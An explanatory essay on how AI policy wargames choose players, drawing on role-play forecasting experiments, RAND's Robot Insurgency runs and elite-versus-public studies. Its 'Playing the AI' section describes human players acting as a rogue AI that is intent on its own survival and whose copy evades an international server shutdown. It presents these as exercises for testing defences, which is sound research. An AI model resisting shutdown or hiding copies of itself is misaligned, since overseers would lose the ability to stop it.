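The dispute over the Euphrates is the closest to an international wargame. In 1975 Syria was filling a reservoir behind a dam on the river. Iraq, which depended on the water, threatened to bomb the dam, and both countries massed troops on the border before Saudi Arabia called them together. Ten groups of students role-played the dispute, and nine ended as the real one did, with Syria releasing more water. Green had disguised the countries, so the students can't have relied on knowledge of the two dictatorships. Their positions in the dispute were apparently enough to lead most groups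 to the real outcome.

Experts who only gave an opinion did no better than the game theorists. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices. The experts were right 32% of the time and the novices 29%, according to *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, an announcement by INFORMS, which published the paper's final version. Long experience didn't help. Management Issues' *In a crisis ignore the experts* reports that experts with less than five years' experience were right 36% of the time and the rest 29%. With about fifty forecasts in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

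Another experiment bears directly on Downes-Martin's doubts. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) tested the common advice to put yourself in the other side's shoes during a dispute. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students to think through each party's point of view and then predict the decision. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the others 33%, against 28% for chance. Groups who acted out the roles reached 60%. Downes-Martin was right, then, that people are bad at predicting what others will decide. But wargame players have to adopt the role's goals and deal with somebody who has different ones, rather than predict a decision, and ordinary students are reasonably good at that.

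Part of the explanation may be that taking a side changes how people read the facts. Green describes an experiment by Babcock and others in which half the participants were told they would represent the complainant in a lawsuit and half the defendant. Both groups then read the same material, but each group's estimate of a fair judgment favoured its own client. A forecaster on neither side doesn't have this bias and may find it hard to imagine how strong it is.

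These results are too limited to show that anyone can play any role. Eight conflicts are a small sample, as Green acknowledges, and nobody chose them at random. He found no similar comparisons except his own and Armstrong's, and both men recommend role-play, the method that won. The role-players also worked in groups while most of the forecasters worked alone, and an hour's discussion without roles might have improved the forecasts too. Still, role-play beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen by luck about once in 256 attempts if the two were equally good.

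The design also gave the players help that an AI wargame can't. They had a list that contained the right answer, and for most of the conflicts Green or Armstrong compiled it after the dispute was over. The descriptions came from observers who knew which facts had mattered. In a game about AGI, nobody knows whether the designer's role brief has left out a rival or legal power that would decide the outcome. Avin and colleagues cite this research as evidence that role-play works. The research supports that claim best for AI wargames that resemble ordinary disputes, such as a regulator and a company bargaining over how long to delay a release, and much less for games in which nobody can list the options.

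The experiments leave open how closely players should resemble the people they represent. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises that they should be "somewhat similar". Green ran two limited tests of this. For the steel company, he asked "natural leaders" among the students to play the chairman and those good with figures to play the finance director or chief planner. Five of these eight groups were right, compared with five of nine groups with random casting. For the nurses' strike, he recruited ten people with relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. They formed two groups, bargained for an hour and a half and failed to agree, although both groups named the real outcome when he asked how the talks would have ended. Two groups are too few to settle the matter, but the professionals took longer than the students and conceded less readily.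 In a two-hour AI wargame, that alone could turn an agreement into a deadlock.

### When the real decision-makers played

In the 1950s, RAND had to decide who should play the governments in its political games. Its mathematicians had tried to build a Cold War game with fixed rules and scores. Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, two sociologists at RAND, thought this simplified politics too much, and had people who studied each government play it. Their article *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959) describes four such games from 1955 and 1956. Three senior State Department diplomats joined RAND's specialists for the last one, which took up most of a month. Players had to act as they expected the governments they played to act, though the American team had more freedom to try out new policies. Goldhamer and Speier made modest claims for the games as predictions, and valued them more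 as a way to make specialists feel the pressure and uncertainty under which governments decide.

In the 1960s, people who held the real offices began to play. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a series of games about Vietnam called SIGMA. The players of SIGMA II-64, held in September 1964, included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the head of the Air Force, General Curtis LeMay. In the game, bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give up the war in the South. Five months later Bundy recommended sustained bombing to President Johnson. The bombing began in March 1965 and failed much as it had in the game.

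Americans also played the North Vietnamese, and these stand-ins seem to have captured Hanoi's stubbornness. But this is one success, and people remember SIGMA because it came true, while games that got an enemy wrong are less likely to become famous. Bundy took part in the game and still recommended the policy that had failed in it. This fits Downes-Martin's first doubt, since by February 1965 Bundy had different information, including news of a deadly attack on an American base.

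Proud Prophet, in June 1983, had even more senior players. According to Paul Bracken's book *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the secretary of defence, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Vessey, made the decisions themselves, secretly and over a secure line. In the game, limited nuclear strikes led to all-out nuclear war, though some strategists had hoped they would persuade the Soviet Union to stop fighting. Bracken believes that this result helped to turn the Reagan administration away from the idea of limited strikes.

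Weinberger had good reason for secrecy, since Moscow would have badly wanted to know how he might react to an attack. A serving official in an AI wargame has a similar reason when asked at what point the United States would sabotage a foreign data centre. The official will probably give the public position if outsiders are watching and may be more open if the game is secret, but then independent researchers can't examine the result.

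### Serving officials, former officials and stand-ins

A serving official knows which powers the office has this year, who is feuding with whom, and how long legal review takes. But the official's boss and colleagues will hear about the game. Downes-Martin observed that players want to win and to prove that their own service's favourite weapon or procedure is the best. He summed up both motives as gaining the approval of one's boss or community, and gave the example "don't let the carriers be sunk". In an AI wargame, an official from a model-testing agency may insist that testing would have caught the problem. A company executive is unlikely to show competitors how the company might cheat on a safety agreement.

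In Downes-Martin's view, a game can provide evidence against a plan but can never establish that it works. Players who protect their agency's plan therefore hide the most useful thing the game could reveal, which is evidence against that plan. He suggests requiring players to report the risks and drawbacks of their own decisions as part of winning, and giving Red a good chance of beating Blue.

High-ranking players can also disrupt a game. In *Your boss, players and sponsor*, Downes-Martin (2012) recounts how a retired three-star officer who was leading a team redesigned a game during play. The game's director lacked the skill and courage to object, and the changes seriously damaged the results for the sponsor, a serving four-star officer. Downes-Martin argues that senior people lose their specialist knowledge as they move into management, and that past success makes them overconfident about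 events they don't control. For these claims he relies on a 1994 book about leadership by Garry Wills and a magazine article by Malcolm Gladwell, which is thin support. The anecdote is more convincing because it will seem plausible to people who have been in meetings with generals.

His solution is to speak to senior players while the game is being designed. The director explains the sponsor's objectives, adopts any good ideas they have, and then asks them to commit to playing the game as designed. Anyone who won't agree should not lead a team. If a senior player tries to change the game anyway, the director should stop play, bring in the sponsor, and record any change and its likely effects in the report. A small research group that is grateful to have a former cabinet member in the room may not have the nerve to do this.

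Former officials, whom RAND uses in some of its games, are a compromise. They can speak more freely than serving officials, and they remember how decisions get stuck. But their knowledge goes out of date, and they may still be loyal to their old agencies. Some also hope to return to government or now advise an AI company, so they aren't much freer to speak than when they were in office.

Stand-ins are easier to find and have less to protect. Green's experiments suggest that they can do well if the role brief contains the important information and an opposing player challenges them. They are a sensible choice for a game that an organiser wants to run twenty times. If only one former official is available, the organiser can make that person an adviser to all the teams. The adviser knows what a president can order, for example, and can correct the moves of the person playing one. This gives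 the adviser less opportunity to dominate a team and improves the play of every government role.

Even experienced players can distrust what they learn from playing a role. In 1999 New Zealand split up a state-owned electricity generator, and Contact Energy, a private competitor, had its executives play the managers of the new companies. Green reports that the company ignored the result because the executives' behaviour in the exercise differed so much from how they believed the market should and would work. One of its managers later told him that the exercise had "foretold the future" and that the company had suffered for ignoring it. The executives predicted their competitors better by playing them than by forecasting what they would do, but trusted the forecast more. This account comes from one interview, but it fits the experiments.

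### Playing the AI

Some AI wargames include a role that no one has ever held. When Steven Adler played the AI in the AI Futures Project's exercise in 2025, no one could tell him what goals a superhuman AI would have or how it would make decisions. Its goals were chosen by dice roll, and Adler notes that the resulting character was intent on its own survival but not evil. He also had to play an AI that became more capable each round without becoming any more intelligent himself.

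A person playing an AI is more limited than any other stand-in. A student playing an Iraqi minister at least shares human traits with the minister, such as disliking losing face and getting tired of arguing. The AI in a scenario may run as thousands of copies and think much faster than its opponents, while the person playing it has one brain and half an hour per round. Players also tend to mirror-image, giving the AI human ambitions or a taste for domination drawn from films. Setting the AI's values by dice reduces this a little because the player must pursue a goal they did not choose, but a human still devises the plans for reaching it.

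Downes-Martin's advice on Red works fairly well here. An organiser who wants to test the other players' defences can ask the person playing the AI to be as dangerous as the scenario permits, without worrying about what a real AI would want. If the human teams lose to somebody like Adler, they would presumably also lose to a cleverer AI. A win offers little reassurance, because they have only beaten a human.

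But a loss can also depend on what the people in the room believe. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an account by a player in another AI 2027 exercise, describes a game in Washington with well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. The AI obviously went rogue, and the players shut it down internationally by unplugging the servers. This took several months, and by then a very capable copy was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the group largely agreed that the copy would probably outmanoeuvre everybody else, but nobody had to play out how. A more sceptical group might have decided that the same outcome was a win for humanity.

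The choices of someone playing an AI therefore can't show what a real system would choose, but they can show which openings a clever person notices from the AI's position, such as a delay between the decision to shut it down and the last server going off. Organisers can now base the role partly on investigations, such as METR's of the Hugging Face break-in, that describe how real AI agents have behaved when they went beyond what their developers intended.

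## How do organisers find and choose players?

Very few people know both AI and the office they would be playing, so organisers usually have to decide which kind of knowledge matters more. That depends on what the game is for. A former national security adviser may be ideal for a game about how the White House would react to news of AGI, but a poor choice for one meant to produce ideas the White House has never considered.

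### Matching players to the purpose

In 2020 Elizabeth Bartels, a wargame designer at RAND, described four kinds of game that can inform policy. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise them, organisers use a system exploration game to draw out experts' ideas of how a problem works and how it may develop. They use an alternative conditions game to see how people's decisions change as circumstances vary, an innovation game to find options that break with the status quo, and an evaluation game to judge the players' actions against a standard. Only the first description specifies who should play, but it is fairly clear from the other games' purposes what kind of players they need.

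Suppose that, in the scenario, a company tells the government somebody has stolen the weights of its best model. To explore the system, the organiser needs people who understand its parts, such as a data-centre security chief, an export-control lawyer and an analyst of Chinese industry. The game's results are the players' beliefs about the problem, so a player whose beliefs have no basis is worse than no player. Ideally there would be two experts on each part, because a lone expert's mistakes will be reported as facts about the problem.

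To compare conditions, the organiser might tell half the groups that China has the weights and the other half that a criminal gang does. The groups then need to be alike, or a difference in their decisions could come from the players. In the Stanford crisis game, according to *Human vs. Machine* (2024), each team was randomly given one of four versions, which varied the AI weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. Random assignment evens out differences between teams only if there are many teams, so forty mid-level officials are more useful for this purpose than four former cabinet members.

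An innovation game needs some players who don't already know the official answer. An insurance underwriter, for instance, might suggest that insurers refuse to cover any company caught running the stolen model. The game also needs someone who can say which ideas are illegal or technically impossible, preferably after the other players have finished proposing ideas.

If the government has a plan for responding to the theft of model weights and wants to know whether its crisis team can carry it out, that team has to play. Even excellent stand-ins would only show their own ability. The organiser also needs assessors who know what a good response looks like and don't report to the players' boss.

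The people who need the lesson should play a teaching game, but they may learn the wrong things from it. Bartels, writing about military education, notes that players in complex role-playing games draw heavily on their own experience, and that an instructor can't check everything they tell each other. Experienced students with different specialities can learn a lot this way. Less experienced students may come away with false beliefs that the game has deeply reinforced, so she recommends correcting and assessing these students afterwards.

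A Pentagon-style organiser would decide which roles the game's purpose requires before thinking of names. *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook* (Markley, 2015) describes how the US Army War College does this. The team starts planning about 100 days before the game. It works out how many groups of players there will be, then what knowledge, experience and perspective each player should bring, and only then lists people. An AI wargame could follow the same order. A description such as "somebody who has enforced chip export controls" is a better starting point than a list of impressive people the organiser knows.

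### How RAND recruited for Robot Insurgency

RAND uses its "Day After AGI" exercises mainly to explore a system and learn which issues, capabilities and plans would become important in a crisis. Smith and colleagues document the recruitment for the four Robot Insurgency runs, held over two months beginning in spring 2025, unusually well.

RAND first looked for officials whose current or most recent office dealt significantly with AI policy. It then added agencies with major national-security responsibilities that AGI might affect. Invitees and RAND's own AI policy experts recommended other people. RAND also invited policymakers who had worked on AI or shown an interest in it, even if their latest job had nothing to do with it. The serving officials, most of them civil servants, came from the Pentagon, the State, Treasury and Commerce Departments, and the intelligence agencies. The former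 officials included deputy secretaries and other political appointees from several administrations.

RAND chose both policymakers who were technical experts and others who were merely interested in AI. The remaining players were analysts from RAND, universities and think tanks, chosen for their familiarity with AI and its implications for national security. Each exercise needed at least ten players, and RAND picked a date when it was confident that enough people from a range of professional backgrounds would attend.

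The following table shows who came. The "principals" are the most senior officials.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
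| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts. Eleven of the officials played in the fourth run, which had no analysts. The other three runs had six officials among 39 players. In the third run, a cabinet-level committee advising the president consisted of one current or former government staff member and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

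RAND drew its players from a mixed pool, but two of the four runs had little mix of backgrounds. The fourth run had no analyst to give officials a second opinion, and the third had only one person who could tell the analysts how a government department would react. The text accompanying the table describes two groups that included principals with direct experience of their roles, and two that mixed former principals with analysts. Anyone who read only that description would assume that every run included a principal.

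One advantage of the uneven groups is that a topic raised in every run is less likely to be a quirk of one profession. The question of a large-scale shutdown came up in all four runs, including one with a room full of officials and one with mostly junior analysts. The public's reaction came up in only two runs, and it would help to know which two. If they were the runs with the most officials, experience of government may have prompted the discussion. But RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which could also explain a difference.

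RAND's description of the players leaves out some people who would have been useful. The players fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, but the department is not among those listed for serving officials, except perhaps through its intelligence office. RAND also doesn't mention anyone from an AI company. Many players thought the government would need AI companies' help to analyse a rogue model, because the companies have the talent, but apparently nobody present could tell them what a company would agree to.

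### Other guest lists

Organisers should also consider what their players fear. *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), another report in the RAND series, describes six runs of a game in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then says it has already achieved it. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those more worried about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. An organiser who recruited through the Pentagon could therefore get a different recommendation from one who recruited through AI safety institutes, even if both sets of players were equally knowledgeable.

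A later report in the series, *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), draws on ten runs with 119 participants, more than twice as many people as Robot Insurgency had. The average group was about the same size, at 12 players. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND drew the players from senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They may well be right, but biosecurity specialists could be expected to recommend this before the game started, so whether the result counts as a discovery depends on how many of the players were biosecurity specialists.

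*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which RAND's European branch used only officials as players. In each of Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a crisis over a government-backed AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. That is at least 45 officials in total, compared with 17 in Robot Insurgency. The players had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks and had to rely on what its developer told them. They concluded that governments need their own technical experts. Engineers might never have discovered this, because they would have felt able to judge the developer's information themselves.

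Canada's government tried a broader mix of participants. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, brought together about 30 people in Ottawa for a full day, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, *AI National Security Scenarios*, 2026). The event was more a scenarios workshop than a wargame. Participants considered five possible futures for 2030, ranging from a standstill in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control.

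When industry representatives take part, an intelligence officer who wonders whether a company could lose control of a model can ask them. But company representatives may play down risks that could lead to regulation, or oversell their technology, and officials may be reluctant to discuss their own weaknesses in front of them. Still, people from all these backgrounds had a chance to challenge the report's central recommendation, that governments start preparing now for AGI or superintelligence within five years. They could also comment on a draft, though the final report does not necessarily reflect all their views.

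### When nobody knows both AI and government

It takes years to learn how a government makes decisions, and most of the people who understand advanced AI have spent those years in companies or universities. AI companies pay far more than governments do, and anyone who moves from a company into government may have to sell their shares or stay out of decisions that affect their old employer. Government offices that test advanced AI are also new. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, dates from 2023, so it has few former officials.

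The company roles are hard to fill too. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but not of what the chief executive of a technology company or the head of an AI laboratory does. Newspapers cover the president every day, while much of what a head of research decides is secret. An organiser who assigns all the available AI experts to advise the governments may have none left to play the companies.

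Organisers can work around the shortage by putting both kinds of knowledge in the same team, for instance by having an engineer and a former Treasury official play the American government together. In its guide to running scenario workshops, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency similarly asks organisers who divide participants into four groups to think about how they will mix and balance perspectives and expertise (CISA, 2023). This takes time, because the engineer and the official have to explain the basics of their fields to each other, and a two-hour game may be half over before they agree on a move. The more senior of the two may also get their way on questions that the other understands better.

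Organisers can give each team a technical adviser who answers questions but has no vote, much like a government's chief scientist, so that the officials still make the decisions. This requires many experts. At four teams per game, the 43 games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed would have required 172 appearances by advisers. The advisers will also disagree. If the American team's adviser expects superhuman AI within a year and the Chinese team's adviser expects it in ten, the Americans may race and the Chinese may wait for reasons that have nothing to do with either country. The organiser can reduce this problem by having the advisers agree beforehand on what is true in the scenario, and by asking notetakers to record the advisers' answers.

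RAND's arrangement, in which one expert briefs the whole group, is cheaper because a single specialist can serve a dozen players. Everybody also hears the same answer. But the expert's opinions, including any mistaken ones, become facts in the game, and the arrangement doesn't help players who don't realise they should ask something. An adviser who sits with the team can interrupt when it is about to make a mistake, which an expert who has finished briefing and is waiting for questions probably won't do.

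The last option, which Downes-Martin recommends, is to have the same core group play repeatedly. Bartels gives two examples from the US Naval War College, its games between the world wars and its Halsey Alfa group, which still produces influential analysis. She thinks this kind of innovation comes from playing a game many times while varying the scenario, roles and rules, with a permanent staff who do research between games. That took years, and decades in her examples, which is a problem for a subject where the technology changes within months. Repeated play also limits the pool to people who can keep coming back, which rules out most deputy secretaries.

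For a small organisation planning three or four games, mixed teams with an expert on call are probably the best value. Putting an adviser in every team makes more sense when the game is about a technical decision, such as whether to accept a company's safety tests, because a single misunderstanding can then determine the outcome.

### Who can actually come

Some of the people invited to play will decline, most obviously because they lack the time. Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack, lasted two days in June 2001. According to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* page, former senior officials played the National Security Council. A minister in office would struggle to spare two days, which is one reason why RAND's exercises last two hours. Busier people can attend a game of that length, but it has room for only a couple of decisions, so organisers learn less from each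 player.

A busy official may also send a deputy, who may send an assistant. The organiser then has to choose between playing with a less senior group and postponing. A minimum number of players increases the pressure, because an organiser who has eight acceptances for a game that needs ten will naturally ask two colleagues to fill the places. Junior analysts at the host institution are the easiest people to find at short notice. This may be why the third Robot Insurgency run had nine junior analysts, though RAND gives no reason.

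Secrecy excludes a different set of people. A classified game lets officials use what they know about foreign AI programmes, but every player needs a security clearance. Many leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens and could not get one. An unclassified game can include them, but officials have to pretend not to know certain things, and when an official says nothing, the other players can't tell whether the official doesn't know the answer or is holding it back.

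The War College has an unusual advantage because up to 80 senior foreign officers study there each year. They don't represent their governments, but they can play foreign roles with more authority than an American who has read about the country. Universities could likewise recruit their mid-career students from abroad for AI wargames. They should ask carefully, because a Chinese official on a study year may face questions at home about having played China in an American exercise.

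Money affects who plays even when players are unpaid. An official or think-tank analyst can usually spend an afternoon at a wargame as part of the job, while a freelance security researcher loses half a day's income. Paying everyone would attract more freelancers, but serving US officials generally can't accept outside pay for their official work. The sponsor may also have preferences about who plays, and Markley warns that a sponsor can limit a game to players from a particular organisation. The War College responds by finding out what perspective the sponsor's preferred players would bring and whether they meet the requirements the College has already set.

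Personal networks shaped who played Intelligence Rising. Of the 43 sessions that Gruetzemacher and colleagues examined, five took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, a movement whose members are often very concerned about AI risk. In the other 38, an existing group arranged for its members to play, and more than half of these sessions were paid workshops. Of the 38, seven were for university courses, seven for think tanks or other non-governmental organisations, six for student groups, six for non-academic training courses, four for AI companies, three for academic groups, two for insurance companies and three for groups classed as "other".

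The categories do not include government, although two of the game's four teams represent governments. Twenty-one of the sessions took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, with eight held entirely online. The facilitators attribute this clustering to word of mouth. In at least 25 of the games, most of the players were working in AI development or governance or training to do so. Word of mouth also tends to make each group similar to the last, because students who enjoy the game tell friends on the same course.

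RAND's method of asking invitees for recommendations has the same weakness, though RAND started from a list of offices and so had to look beyond people it already knew. Recommendations are valuable because an expert knows which colleagues understand the subject and which only have the job title. An organiser can get some of this benefit, and rely less on a single circle of contacts, by asking each invitee to name somebody they disagree with. The War College also keeps a database of former players and their qualifications, which an organiser can use to fill a specific gap and to notice when the same person has played many times.

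Members of Congress and their staff rarely appear on such lists. In a chapter of *Forging Wargamers* (Bae 2022), Brooke Taylor argues for including more of them in wargames so that they understand what the military needs. The case for including them in AI wargames is at least as strong, because a congressional aide would know much better than a RAND analyst whether Congress would pay for nationalising an AI company.

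### What to disclose about the players

Readers can allow for most of these problems if they know who played. A headcount with a phrase such as "senior officials and experts" isn't enough, because it would describe neither the third nor the fourth run of Robot Insurgency well and would do little to distinguish them.

RAND's table is a good model because it separates the runs, but it could easily be more informative. It combines current and former officials, who have different reasons to hold back, and it combines RAND's own staff with outsiders. It sorts players by rank and employer, so it doesn't show the mix of technical and non-technical policymakers that RAND considered important. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, by contrast, report how many of their games included people who worked on AI, but little about the players' seniority or experience of government. The Stanford researchers surveyed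 their players before and after the game, asking about expertise, age, gender and education. A short form of this kind is the easiest way to collect the information, and organisers who test players' knowledge at registration can add the scores.

The report should also list who played each role. It makes a great difference whether the one former deputy secretary in a run played the defence secretary or the head of an AI company. Readers need to know how the organisers found the players, how many people declined, who paid, and whether anybody had played before. The list should include any technical advisers, with a note of what the teams asked them. If a finding came from only some of the runs, the report should identify those runs.

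All this could fit into a short paragraph for each run, as in this imaginary example: "Run 2 had eleven players from 34 invitations. A former Commerce official played the president, and two AI researchers with no government experience played the Chinese leadership. Four players worked for the organiser. Nobody had worked on semiconductors, and the team's only question to the technical adviser was about chips." A reader would then know to be careful with that run's conclusions about China.

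Confidentiality can make it hard to report who played. The Ottawa workshop took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. As a compromise, the War College's reports usually list the players' names and employers, leaving out anyone who objects, but don't attribute comments to any person or organisation. CISA's guide suggests giving all participants one another's biographies before the event, if the sponsor permits it.

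A report can identify players without naming them. If it describes a player as a former deputy secretary of the Treasury who had worked on AI, other officials in Washington will guess who it was. Organisers can use a vaguer description, such as "a former senior economic official", and should agree on the wording with the player before the game, while the player can still decline to take part.

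## Do experts, novices and language models play differently?

An organiser who can't get a deputy secretary will usually settle for an analyst or a student, and some now try a language model. The substitution does little harm if the substitute would make the same decisions as the official. Researchers have tested this by giving the same problem to different kinds of players and comparing their decisions. Nearly all of these studies are about terrorism, nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or ordinary politics, so they apply to AI wargames only by analogy. The Stanford crisis game involves a decision about AI, but it compares experts with language models, not with novices.

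### Differences in level and in response

Suppose a wargame is about an AI model that has copied itself onto outside computers. The organiser tells half the teams that the computers belong to an American university and the other half that they are in China, then counts the teams that advise shutting the model down everywhere. Among teams of officials, 40% advise it in the university version and 60% in the China version, compared with 10% and 30% among teams of students.

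The officials' figure for a shutdown is 30 percentage points higher than the students' in both versions, which is a difference in level. Moving the copy to China adds 20 points for each group, so their response to the change is the same. An organiser who had only students would get those 20 points right, because the students' reluctance to shut the model down lowers both of their figures equally and cancels out in the subtraction. But the organiser would badly underestimate how likely the government is to order a shutdown. If the students had answered 10% in both versions, they would differ from the officials in response, and an experiment with only students would wrongly suggest that the copy's location doesn't matter.

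Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, use this reasoning to defend SIGNAL, a nuclear wargame that members of the public can play online. They compare how players behave in two versions of a game, and argue that the comparison is sound even if players don't behave as they would in the real world. That is true within the game, but to conclude anything about real governments, we must also assume that officials would respond to the difference between the versions much as the players did. Lakkaraju and colleagues accept that only experiments can settle whether non-experts act like experts.

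Most AI wargames lack this protection because they have no second version to compare. RAND reports which capabilities its players wanted, and the Intelligence Rising facilitators report that no team delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns. These findings describe what the players chose, so an unusually hawkish or cautious group would change them directly. RAND also found that the Robot Insurgency players' advice changed with whom they suspected of the attack, but the suspicion may not have caused the change, because the players formed it themselves. Somebody who already distrusted China may have been quicker both to blame it and to want a military response.

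### Students and military officers

Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, gave military officers and students at an American public university the same decision about counterterrorism. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, while more than 90% of the officers recommended doing something. The officers were also more likely to settle for an option that was good enough, and the students to look for the best one.

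The same gap could easily appear in a wargame about a rogue AI. Students might wait for better evidence while officers disconnected a data centre, and a reader who knew only that the players had "advised the president" would draw opposite lessons from the two games. Mintz and colleagues conclude that students are risky stand-ins for national-security policymakers but may be able to represent the public, which could make them useful in a game about a public revolt against AI companies.

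The officers' answers also show how groups that start at different levels can seem to respond differently to the same change. If the experimenters had made the threat more serious, the share of officers in favour of action could have risen by less than 10 points before reaching 100%, while the students' share could have risen by more than 33. The students would have seemed far more sensitive to the threat only because their share had more room to rise. An organiser can reduce this problem by recording how far players would go, say from a public warning to an airstrike, instead of only whether they would act.

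Students did much better in Green and Armstrong's role-play experiments, where bargaining with an opponent may have made up for some of their inexperience.

### Do leaders react as the public does?

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and on ordinary people. Each experiment varied something at random, and Kertzer compared how strongly the two groups reacted. Their reactions differed significantly in 39 of 162 comparisons (24%). After he corrected for the false positives expected from so many tests, 19 (12%) remained significant. This seems encouraging for organisers who have to use stand-ins.

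Guntermann and Lenz (2022) tested Kertzer's result in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. They removed 23 comparisons that they thought didn't belong, such as placebos and non-political questions, and pooled nearly identical ones. The share of comparisons in which elites and the public reacted differently rose from 12% to 23%, but they still considered Kertzer's claim broadly intact.

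A greater concern was that most of the experiments had hardly affected either group. Of the 139 remaining changes, only 28 had a statistically significant effect on the ordinary people and only 30 on the elites. If neither group reacts to a change, their reactions match, but that isn't much evidence that the groups think alike. The two groups' reactions differed significantly in 43% of the cases where the ordinary people reacted and in 63% of the cases where the elites did.

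These higher percentages probably overstate how often the two groups differ. Selecting experiments with a clear effect on elites favours those in which chance inflated that effect, and chance is unlikely to have inflated the effect on the public as well. Leaders and the public therefore probably respond differently between 12% and 63% of the time, which is a wide range for planning a wargame. Guntermann and Lenz avoid drawing strong conclusions from about thirty cases.

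Only 13 of the 139 effects came with a check that participants had noticed the change. AI wargame organisers can easily add one. If half the teams read that the escaped model is in China, a question after the first turn will show whether they noticed. If officials and students both missed that sentence, similar play shouldn't count as evidence that they think alike.

Kertzer also compared the attitudes of 5,741 foreign-policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public, using American surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the two groups ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for demographic characteristics, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from the kind of people who become leaders rather than what they learned in office. This is a modest argument for choosing stand-ins who resemble officials in age and education.

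But a high correlation means only that policies popular with one group tend to be popular with the other. The correlation could be perfect even if leaders were 20 points more willing than the public to use force on every question. Survey respondents also give opinions rather than make decisions in a crisis with an opponent waiting to respond.

### Nuclear and cyber wargames

In SIGNAL, players do compete against each other for infrastructure, resources and territory. Three players run imaginary countries on a map of hexagons for five rounds, and two of the countries have nuclear weapons. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed 425 online games with 1,275 players, recruited through a university laboratory, a convenience sample and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In 216 of the games, the nuclear powers also had "tailored" weapons,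 which either have a low explosive yield or disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

Games with more players who had a degree, had worked in national security or reported knowing about nuclear issues were about as likely as other games to involve nuclear use. But the odds that somebody would use a high-yield weapon rose by about 40% for each additional player with a national-security background. Players who reported knowing about nuclear issues had about 26% lower odds of using nuclear weapons first, though the evidence for this is weak. Women had about 28% lower odds than men of using them first. Reddie and Goldblum tested dozens of such relationships, so one or two of these differences could easily be due to chance.

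SIGNAL's players rated their own knowledge, and self-ratings are a poor guide to knowledge of AI, at least. Very few players were over 50. The study therefore compares people who claim some expertise with people who don't, and can't show how a general or a former cabinet member would play. Its regressions show whether experts used nuclear weapons more often than other players, but not whether the new weapons changed experts' behaviour more.

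The Project on Nuclear Gaming, which developed SIGNAL, also made a board version for knowledgeable and expert players. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe 44 games of it at four events in 2018 and 2019. Comparing these with the online games wouldn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the board players talked face to face while the online players typed messages. An exercise's format can affect its results considerably. When Reddie and Goldblum surveyed people about similar situations, the tailored weapons made escalation significantly more likely, but in the game the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

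The International Crisis Wargame, which Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues at the US Naval War College developed in 2018, has players better suited to this question. They include students and people from government, the military and industry, according to the archive's record of the game, Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game*. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) presents the game as a model of how to make wargames more like experiments, by repeating the game and controlling what differs between runs.

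In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) divided 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an imaginary country in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear power. They randomly gave each team one of four situations: a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, a weakness in its own, both or neither. Teams that could hack the enemy became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. A weakness in their own system encouraged teams to let lower-ranking commanders or automated systems launch nuclear weapons, but it didn't make teams rush to use them.

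These findings are about how players respond, so they can hold even if the players are more or less warlike than a real cabinet, provided that real ministers would also become overconfident. The automation result involves something close to an AI decision, handing control to a machine, but the game is about cyberattacks and its players weren't choosing how to govern AI.

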